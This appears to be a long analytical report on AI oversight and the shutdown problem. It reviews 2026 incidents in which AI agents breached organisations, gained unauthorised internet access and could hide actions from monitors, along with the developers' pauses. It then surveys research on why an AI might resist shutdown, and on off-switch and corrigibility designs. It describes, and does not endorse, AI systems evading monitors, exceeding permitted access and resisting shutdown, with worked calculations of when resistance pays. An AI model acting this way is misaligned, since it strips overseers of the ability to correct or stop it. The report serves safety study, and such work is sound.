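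OpenAI also set targets for the next two parts of the lag. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been breached, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default, so nobody has to argue for a pause first. The one-hour row in the table shows how little capability would grow if the teams met both targets, even with a doubling time of three days. But the clock starts only when a monitor picks something up, so the targets would have made no difference to an incident that no monitor covered.

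Anthropic tries to intervene before an agent acts. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and Mint reports that a monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. It blocked about 21,000 out of a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system reviews agents' past actions to catch behaviour that develops gradually. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

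At this scale people can't notice most problems themselves. They depend on AI to pick out the 50 transcripts, and they would struggle to detect a fault in how it picks them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking whether oversight keeps pace as AI takes over research, because the usual capability tests may not show whether it does.

### The pauses of July to September 2026

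OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by repeatedly interrupting its most advanced work over the following two months, a much broader response than shutting down one service.

| Start | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Some workloads, one by one, under stricter controls |
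| July or August | The attack, and early test results for Astra, an unreleased model | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The run itself |
| 7 August | Test results for Astra | Work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | Different for each workload | Work that had moved to more secure systems, with safety research first in line |
| 20 September | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both, with internet access barred |

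The pause of 7 August was a response to Astra's possible capabilities, before the model had done any known harm. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded from its tests that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI defines a model with such capabilities as one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

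OpenAI's figures for the next week show that a pause on one model can do little to slow the rest of a company. The number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but the number working on other models rose by 17.2 per cent. This made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so total use fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI itself concludes that when a rule makes compute unavailable for one purpose, it will be used for another. The restriction may still have been worthwhile, since Astra was the model that worried OpenAI. But it did very little to slow the self-improvement loop, unless the other models were much less useful for research.

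OpenAI responded faster in September than in July. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the incident to 20 September. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so OpenAI must have paused training on the day of the incident. The same steps took nine days in July.

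Anthropic also intervened. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI's two-week pause also applied to part of its training. The September pause was broader, but neither company stopped all AI research.

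OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown ways to reach the internet. It reported on 23 October that it had fixed these. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. An agent that can hide its actions can delay detection indefinitely, which lengthens the response lag. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in use, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this.

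Progress and incidents both continued in the autumn. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test, published on 17 November, of two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. *Our latest work* also lists three October incidents involving Epoch AI's website and agents in an evaluation run by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. When a developer tightens its own systems, that doesn't protect the systems of every firm that tests or uses its models.

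### Would people correct what they notice?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), treats correction as a separate step in the argument for catastrophe. He argues that even if developers release AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, those systems won't necessarily end up in control. Weaker systems would probably misbehave before stronger ones do, in laboratories or in ways that cause limited harm. These warning shots would give researchers concrete failures to study. They would also give companies, customers and governments reasons to act, since hardly anyone wants to use a system that deceives or attacks its owner.

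Carlsmith then explains that this might not be enough, because recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and training can remove the visible misbehaviour while leaving its cause in place. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that releases a risky system receives most of the profit while everyone else bears much of the risk. If the developer expects its rivals to go ahead, it may think holding back would sacrifice its position for nothing. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, though one would leave less time for these corrections.

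He estimated a 40 per cent chance that AI systems would go on to disempower humanity permanently if their power-seeking had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. That leaves a 60 per cent chance that people would correct the problem, though only after that damage had been done. He stresses that these are one person's judgements, but they contradict the common assumption that a misaligned AI, once released, is certain to win.

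The events of 2026 support the hopeful half of his account better than one might have expected. After warning shots far smaller than he had in mind, the developers stopped some of their work, widened their monitoring and published much of what they had learned, despite competition. But the longest interruption with a known end date delayed only one OpenAI training run by a few weeks, and the company could use most of its chips for other work in the meantime. Whether a company would accept a year-long pause while its rivals kept training is a much harder question, which the events of 2026 don't resolve.

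The companies describe the pressure much as Carlsmith does. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reproduced a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for regulation and a broader slowdown, President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that companies would set a safe pace by themselves.

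Developers also have to correct faults as quickly as the loop produces new models. Suppose a company takes four months to find out why a model misbehaved. If a new generation arrives every year, the company can use the lesson in training the successor. If one arrives every two months, the successor will be in use before anyone understands the fault, and may have helped to build the model after it.

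### A decision point in fiction

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), an American company called OpenBrain uses an AI called Agent-4 to do most of its research. Its safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company's intentions. The story leaks to the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide, in the middle of a takeoff, whether to keep using the system. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind.

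The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 at work, more training makes the warning signs disappear, and the AI's successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and later shuts it down, and the company goes back to older models whose reasoning people can follow. Both endings are fiction, so they aren't evidence about which choice would work or whether anyone will face it.

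In this scenario, people have largely noticed the problem by the time the committee meets, and they can still carry out a decision. Deciding is the hardest of the three parts of the response lag, because the evidence is ambiguous and a two-month lead leaves little time for a long inquiry. The copies of Agent-4 also think about 50 times as fast as people, so each week the committee deliberates gives them nearly a year of thinking time.

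## Why might an AI resist being switched off?

The usual reason for expecting an AI to resist being switched off is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is one of these means. Bostrom later listed it alongside gaining resources, improving one's own intelligence and keeping one's goals unchanged. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *The shutdown problem*, Thornley 2024).

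An AI could resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 100 to finishing a task and 0 to leaving it unfinished. There is a 20 per cent chance that people will shut it down first. It can rule this out, perhaps by copying itself to another machine, but the delay would lower its utility by 1. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 = 80 if it complies and 100 − 1 = 99 if it resists, so it resists. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting grains of sand.

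If V is the value of finishing, p the probability of shutdown and c the cost of preventing it, resistance pays whenever

p × V > c

This assumes that resistance always works. If people noticed the attempt half the time and shut the agent down at once, resisting would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49, and the agent would comply. But it would stop complying once it learned to hide the attempt, so a weak agent's obedience is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

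### Higher stakes in a takeoff

An agent that expects to improve itself has more to lose from a shutdown, as the inequality above implies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects to become far more capable, or to build successors that are, and values what it could then achieve at 10,000. A 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown now lowers its expected value by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so it would give up 1 to remove that chance. It would do so whenever the chance of shutdown was above 0.01 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when its task was worth only 100.

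Developers therefore can't make an off switch acceptable to such an agent just by promising to use it rarely. The agent might resist a pause less than a shutdown, since a pause only delays progress toward its goal, unless it expects people to use the pause to change that goal. It might also accept shutdown if a successor with the same goal were already running, and protect the successor instead.

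The stakes rise in this way only for open-ended goals. The coffee robot can complete its goal, so it can never get more than its 10, however clever it becomes. But a company that wants an AI to do its research would presumably want it to have a goal like making as many discoveries as possible, which is open-ended.

### How many goals favour staying on?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the argument that AI would resist being switched off merely projects human instincts onto machines. The paper cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who suspect that it does. In their view, people want to survive because they evolved to, and there is no reason to expect the same of AI, which did not evolve.

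They modelled the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, its actions determine how likely each state is to come next, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. They asked which actions would be best under most reward functions, rather than under a single one.

A simple example, made up for this report, shows how equal chances alone can favor staying on. An agent can either shut down for good or keep running and settle permanently in any one of three other end states. It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the reward of its final state matters. If the rewards of all four end states, including shutdown, are drawn at random from the same continuous range, each state has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best in three cases out of four.

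The proof by Turner and colleagues compares a reward function with its rearrangements, in which the same rewards belong to different states, so it doesn't require random draws. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 9, A has 5, B has 3 and C has 1. This agent chooses shutdown, but swapping the 9 with the reward of A, B or C produces an agent that stays on. Of the 24 ways to distribute the four numbers, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour staying on. In general, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour ending in another state as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by the ghosts can do nothing more, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, although most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

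An AI could avoid shutdown without having a survival instinct, because it could get most of the things it might want only by staying on. LeCun and Zador may well be right that an AI would have no such instinct, but their objection rules out resistance only if AI systems also lack goals that extend past the moment of shutdown.

But the theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally, and for the shutdown result it must also care about average reward over an unlimited future. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner cautions that the policies AI systems learn are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe everything relevant.

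"Most" here also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although developers don't assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The proportion also depends on how finely the modeller divides the end states. If A is split into two slightly different states, staying on becomes best in four cases out of five, though the agent's situation hasn't changed. The example gives a reason to expect some tendency to stay on, but three in four is not an estimate of how often a real AI would resist.

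Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that "power" in their theory means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent would unsurprisingly seek that, but it doesn't follow that the agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. This is a good reply to the conjecture, but it matters less for shutdown, because an AI could prevent its own shutdown without wanting to disempower humanity.

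### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks which kinds of preference lead an agent to interfere with a shutdown button, whereas Turner and colleagues count goals. In his first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These options affect only the probability that someone presses the button, say 20 per cent if the agent leaves it alone, 5 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one.

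The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and takes into account what it would do then.
3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
4. It doesn't mind when probability shifts between prospects it is indifferent between.
5. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
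6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of X at the expense of Y.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers the other future. Even a slight preference is enough, because in this setting the agent gives up nothing by manipulating the button. The theorem's conditions are weaker than maximising expected utility, so it covers more agents than the simple sum does. The theorem also shows that an off switch can fail when the agent wants it pressed, since the agent could stop useful work by pressing the button itself, or misbehave until people press it.

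The second theorem shows why it is hard for an agent to have no preference about the button if it can compare every pair of prospects, a condition called completeness. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 5, it must prefer that short life to a long one with 4. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. That allows indifference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, and in the other 30 or more the agent prefers either the short life or the long one. Thornley's proposed design gives up completeness.

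The time and resources needed to interfere with a shutdown button may not deter an agent. The third theorem links an agent's patience to how much it will sacrifice to influence the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down tonight and spending tomorrow idle before shutting down. It then prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and shutting down tonight, so it would give up everything it could have discovered today to avoid tonight's shutdown. An agent that preferred to shut down early could be willing to give up discoveries to make that happen instead.

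An impatient agent would give up less to avoid shutdown. Suppose it halves the value of a payoff for every step it has to wait. A payoff of 10,000 ten steps away is then worth about 10 to it now, and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing that payoff reduces its expected value by only about 0.01. The agent wouldn't give up 1 to avoid shutdown, but it also wouldn't do research that takes ten steps to produce results. Thornley calls this a worrying trade-off, and it would be especially awkward in a takeoff, where developers want AI to take on longer and longer projects.

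### Training an aversion to tampering

The third condition looks the easiest of the six to break. Developers could penalise an agent during training whenever it blocks the button, until it dislikes doing so. Thornley doubts that this would be enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods it was punished for. It could still, for example, talk people out of pressing the button with misleading arguments, build a decoy button, or create new versions of itself that don't respond to the real one.

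The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose that resisting reduces the agent's payoff by 1, as before, and that its aversion is equivalent to losing another 30. If the task is worth 100 and the chance of shutdown is 20 per cent, resisting saves an expected 20 but loses 31, so the agent complies. If the task is worth 10,000, resisting saves an expected 2,000 and still loses only 31, so the agent resists. An agent that passed every test before a takeoff might therefore resist during one, even with its aversion unchanged.

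Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that Thornley's third condition overlooks the ordinary fact that preferences can change in response to a request. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the disgusting things he finds on walks, but when told to drop them, he prefers to drop them. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running until it is asked to stop, and then prefer to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and thwarting one. A request could also change what the agent expects to happen if it keeps running, because people presumably have a reason for asking.

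Thornley would answer that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people's wishes reliably. Thorstad replies that an AI can fall well short of always doing what people want and still care enough not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right about what the AI does once someone has made a request, but the theorem also covers what it does beforehand. A dog that drops things when told may still learn to eat where its owner can't see, and an AI that would obey any request might similarly prefer that nobody find a reason to make one.

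### Would random goals favour survival?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in a single choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either. So if an AI must choose between shutting down and staying on, and no further choices follow, it is as likely to prefer one as the other.

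The three-in-four result differs from Gallow's partly because staying on led to further choices, and partly because it assumed that the agent cares only about where it ends up. Gallow lets the agent care about how it gets there, so an AI devoted to calculating the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to fight anyone.

When an agent makes a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias toward acts that leave more choices for later. In one of his examples, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If its desires are random, it will probably wait, because one of the many later prizes is likely to suit it better than today's. He also finds biases toward acts that leave less to chance and toward keeping one's desires.

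He denies that any of these amounts to a bias toward survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again. Most of the plans it could adopt begin with playing, so an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

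The example works because the safe option ends the game, leaving no further choices. In an ordinary shutdown, an AI loses both its survival and its future choices, so the bias toward more choices that Gallow describes counts against accepting it. His result undermines the idea of a general drive to survive, but it leaves some reason to expect an AI to resist being switched off. He would reply that the bias may be small. In a single choice among three acts, random desires favour any given act, including shutting down, at least 25 per cent of the time.

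Gallow is more persuasive on what an AI would give up by resisting shutdown. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources. Survival can therefore be useful to an agent without being worth the time and resources needed to secure it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the argument for instrumental convergence also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

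### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow by defining power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one situation offers every possibility that a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first lets the agent improve on the second in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

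Suppose the world will end up in one of three conditions, each with a probability of one third if an AI agent shuts down. If the agent stays on, it can move one percentage point of probability from any condition to any other. Unless it values all three equally, it can then make a better condition more likely and a worse one less likely, so staying on is better for it whatever its goal. Tarsney adds that the agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to stay on.

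The argument relies on the idealisation, which Tarsney acknowledges, that a surviving agent can bring about whatever would have happened without it simply by doing nothing. An AI that has survived by defying its developers can't do that, because they know it defied them and will treat it differently. Although resistance opens some possibilities, it closes others, such as continued cooperation with people.

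Tarsney proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give it without information about its goals. He thinks instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for many different goals, predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This argument for expecting an AI to resist shutdown is therefore weakest for today's agents, which depend on their developers for chips and electricity, and would become stronger as a takeoff proceeded.

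### Do trained systems have goals of this kind?

Gallow and Tarsney assume an agent that maximises expected utility, but a trained neural network may not do this. A common argument is that training would push it towards doing so, because agents with inconsistent preferences suffer avoidable losses that an optimisation process would remove. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, even though his own results assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

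But an AI doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to resist shutdown. Developers reward AI agents for finishing long tasks despite obstacles, and an agent that has learned to work around a broken tool might treat a shutdown command as one more obstacle. Researchers can find out how often this happens through experiments, but not from the theorems.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the work of Turner and colleagues to trained agents. As Thorstad explains their result, an agent must have learned some reward function that produces the best behaviour in every situation it met during training. Many reward functions meet that requirement and differ only in situations the agent has never met. Krakovna and Kramar treat them all as equally likely. In a new situation where the agent can shut down or move on to several other states, most of these reward functions favour moving on,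 for the same reason as in the example with two doors.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that an agent in an unfamiliar situation is equally likely to take any available action. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably walk away, because they have learned not to steal. Thinking of more things to do with the snake doesn't make theft more likely. Current models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. This is a strong objection to assuming that training has no effect outside the situations it covered. But training that rewards both obedience and finishing the job doesn't determine which lesson an agent will apply when the two conflict. Thorstad agrees that more experience with shutdown requests during training could improve safety.

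He also argues that the case for existential risk depends on showing that an AI would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also set back most goals, and an AI that gave any real weight to human welfare would have a strong reason to stop. That reason applies only if the AI can tell that a catastrophe is coming. During a takeoff, developers would more often be acting on a suspicion, as the committee in *AI 2027* does. An AI that cared about people but was confident that its plan was harmless could still conclude that shutting it down would be a mistake.

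## Does uncertainty about what people want make an AI accept the off switch?

An AI that is unsure whether its plan is harmless could treat an order to stop as evidence that the plan is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game on this idea. Its players are a person and a robot whose goal is to give the person what they want. The person knows what they want but can't write it down completely, and the robot doesn't know exactly what it is.

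The robot is considering one action and moves first. It can

- act at once, bypassing the off switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell the person what it intends to do, and wait.

If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore leaves its off switch enabled, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

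Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot doesn't need a special rule about off switches, because the person's decision gives it useful information. This works only if the robot believes that the decision depends on how good the action is. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch.

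### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4, so if the person is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot acts without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch.

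They also analyse a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best move is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track the action's value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

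In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow the robot's beliefs to follow any distribution, not just a bell curve. Greater uncertainty then doesn't always give the robot a stronger reason to wait for a human's decision. A robot that thinks an action is worth either 1 or 1,000 is very uncertain, but it gains nothing by waiting, because the action is good either way. It has a reason to wait only if it thinks the action might be harmful.

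Wängberg and colleagues also let the person's error rate differ between good and bad actions. If the person wrongly stops good actions at rate f and wrongly allows bad ones at rate m, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 6f − 4m. With a careless person who allows everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to avoid the switch. With a cautious person who never allows a bad action, the robot has a reason to avoid the switch if the person stops more than two-thirds of the good ones. When the robot is 95 per cent sure that its action is good, that threshold falls to about one good action in 19.

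Developers who want to catch dangerous behaviour early have to accept false alarms, as OpenAI does with its pause-by-default rule. A robot of this kind would have more reason to evade these developers than lax ones, though it loses much less from a short pause than from a permanent shutdown.

### A robot that keeps learning

As the robot learns what people want, it has less to gain from asking them. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −10, and only how sure the robot is that the action is good changes.

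| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

If the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot waits only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A person who errs 10 per cent of the time can switch off the robot in the first two rows but not in the last two, even though their judgement is just as good there.

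Even a person with perfect judgement may lose control if waiting reduces the robot's payoff. If waiting reduces it by 1, the robot that is 95 per cent sure acts at once, because asking would gain it only 0.5. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when communication reduces the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, however good the person's judgement. During a takeoff, the loss from waiting would presumably grow as AI came to think faster than the people it was waiting for.

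Raising the stakes has the opposite effect. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the robot that is 95 per cent sure tolerates an error rate of about 34 per cent instead of 5. An AI that took possible disaster seriously would therefore have a reason to wait for much longer.

Designers could also keep the robot uncertain on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful. A robot that is less confident than its evidence justifies often fails to pick the best action, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The loss would be large for a developer that wants an AI to do its research.

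In the original game, the robot's uncertainty is assumed. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that works out a person's preferences from a series of orders and may disobey any of them. They prove that if the person sometimes gives the wrong order, the best robot of this kind serves that person better than one that always obeys. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when that order was the best one available.

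If the robot's beliefs are accurate, people should want it to overrule them when it is more likely to be right. A robot that is right 95 per cent of the time does more good by overruling someone who is right 90 per cent of the time than by obeying them. But people most need an off switch when the robot is confident and wrong.

### Errors in the robot's model

Milli and colleagues test what happens when a robot's model of human preferences leaves out something people care about. Suppose a delivery robot considers only time and cost, and assumes that people want less of both. Its owner orders it to take a slower, more expensive road because the usual one passes a school. The robot can't represent any preference that would justify this order, so it concludes that the owner has made a mistake and takes the usual road. In the simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features obeyed too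 little, and people could have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do well.

Milli and colleagues suggest a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders regardless, while calculating whether it would have followed each one based on its own model. If the answer is often no, it keeps obeying. With ten such orders, this robot did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

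*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this check would miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory of robots that learn what people want while helping them.) Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same one, and the robot does the worse one whenever it tries to do either. When the person keeps ordering the better action, the software counts its predictions of the orders as perfect. The robot then passes the check and does the worse action indefinitely, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

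Carey's main example is a sign error. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot calculates the action's value as 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but it calculates that the action is better in both cases, so it takes the action whatever the person orders. Half the time the action is really worth −50, so there is a 5 per cent chance that the person loses 50, an expected loss of 2.5. That is more than the 2 the person can gain at most from the game, so the person would be better off without the robot. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the robot expects at least 2 from ignoring it and 0 from obeying.

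The game is again worth playing if the robot's software forces it to obey shutdown orders. The person orders the safe alternative, then orders a shutdown if the robot starts the other action anyway. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which nobody can give the shutdown order, it takes that route and the loss returns.

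Carey's broader objection seems to me the most serious one here. People need an off switch mainly when something else has already gone wrong, but the off-switch game makes the switch depend on the robot having the right beliefs and model of human preferences, which are among the things most likely to have failed. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works despite large errors in the rest of the system. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't design one.

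### When the AI knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows what the action is worth. Garber and colleagues instead let each player have information the other lacks. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they showed that this private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

We can see a likely reason from the earlier numbers. Suppose the robot has evidence that makes it 95 per cent sure its action is good. The person can't see this evidence and, despite reasoning flawlessly from what they have, makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time. The robot treats this as the person's error rate and tolerates only 5 per cent, so it acts at once. It does so even though it wants exactly what the person wants and neither of them has made a mistake in reasoning. Showing the person the evidence might remove the problem, but people may not be able to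 understand the evidence of a system far more capable than they are.

The robot may also have other ways to find out what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. In the first example, waiting is worth 5 if the person errs 10 per cent of the time. If the robot's own investigation would err 2 per cent of the time, completing it is worth 5.8, and the robot would have a reason to disconnect the switch if people might use it before the investigation was complete. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on which sources of information the AI has, as well as on whether its confidence matches its accuracy. An AI that has read most of what people have written already has a great deal of evidence about their preferences beyond what its operators do.

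In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions two further assumptions, that an AI values learning and that it is certain to learn people's actual preferences by deferring. Doubt about what it will learn affects the AI in the same way as human error. An AI that doesn't maximise expected utility might not value learning, since some other decision rules can favour turning down free information. This possibility matters less in the simplest version of the game, where the person makes no mistakes. Waiting then gives the same result as acting when the action is good and a better result when it is bad, so almost any sensible rule favours waiting. The objection is stronger when the AI listens to people and then makes the decision itself.

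### Ranking the shutdown order above the task

Benavoli and colleagues defend the original approach but add to it. In their version, the person first tells the robot which of various options they prefer. The robot estimates the person's utility function from these answers, then acts, does nothing or defers. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that relies on a single best estimate never defers. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy answers each, robots that also tracked how wrong their estimates might be sometimes deferred, even when they calculated this only roughly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) had already concluded that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

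Some apparent mistakes come from how developers ask people about their preferences. A person may be unable to rank two options because each is better in a different respect. If forced to pick one, they may choose differently on different days, and the robot will treat this as poor judgement. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that they can't compare the options, which makes their preferences incomplete.

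They don't rely on uncertainty for shutdown itself. One way to make a robot comply is to give it a bonus for following a shutdown order. If its task is worth at most 100, a bonus of 150 is enough, but three such tasks together could outweigh it. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but then every plan that earned it would be infinitely valuable, and the robot couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one.

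The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares its options by whether they follow the person's instruction and considers the task only to break a tie. The table gives these two values as a pair, where v is the value of the task.

| The person's instruction | Robot keeps running | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | (1, v) | (0, v) |
| Shut down | (0, v) | (1, v) |

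The robot prefers following a shutdown order with a task value of 5 to ignoring it with a task value of a million. These preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning no number of smaller gains can add up to the larger one. The robot obeys even if it is certain that the person is wrong, so the limits on human error no longer apply. It also has no reason to shut itself down when the person wants it on. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a similar ranking for an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

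Training could easily fail to produce this ranking. If the training data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the robot will learn to prefer being on or being off, whichever people chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the top level and letting the robot learn only the value of the task. They leave open how to do this in a real system. They also concede that Garber and colleagues' objection undermines their own guarantees, because people and AI systems with different beliefs may make different decisions even if they want the same things.

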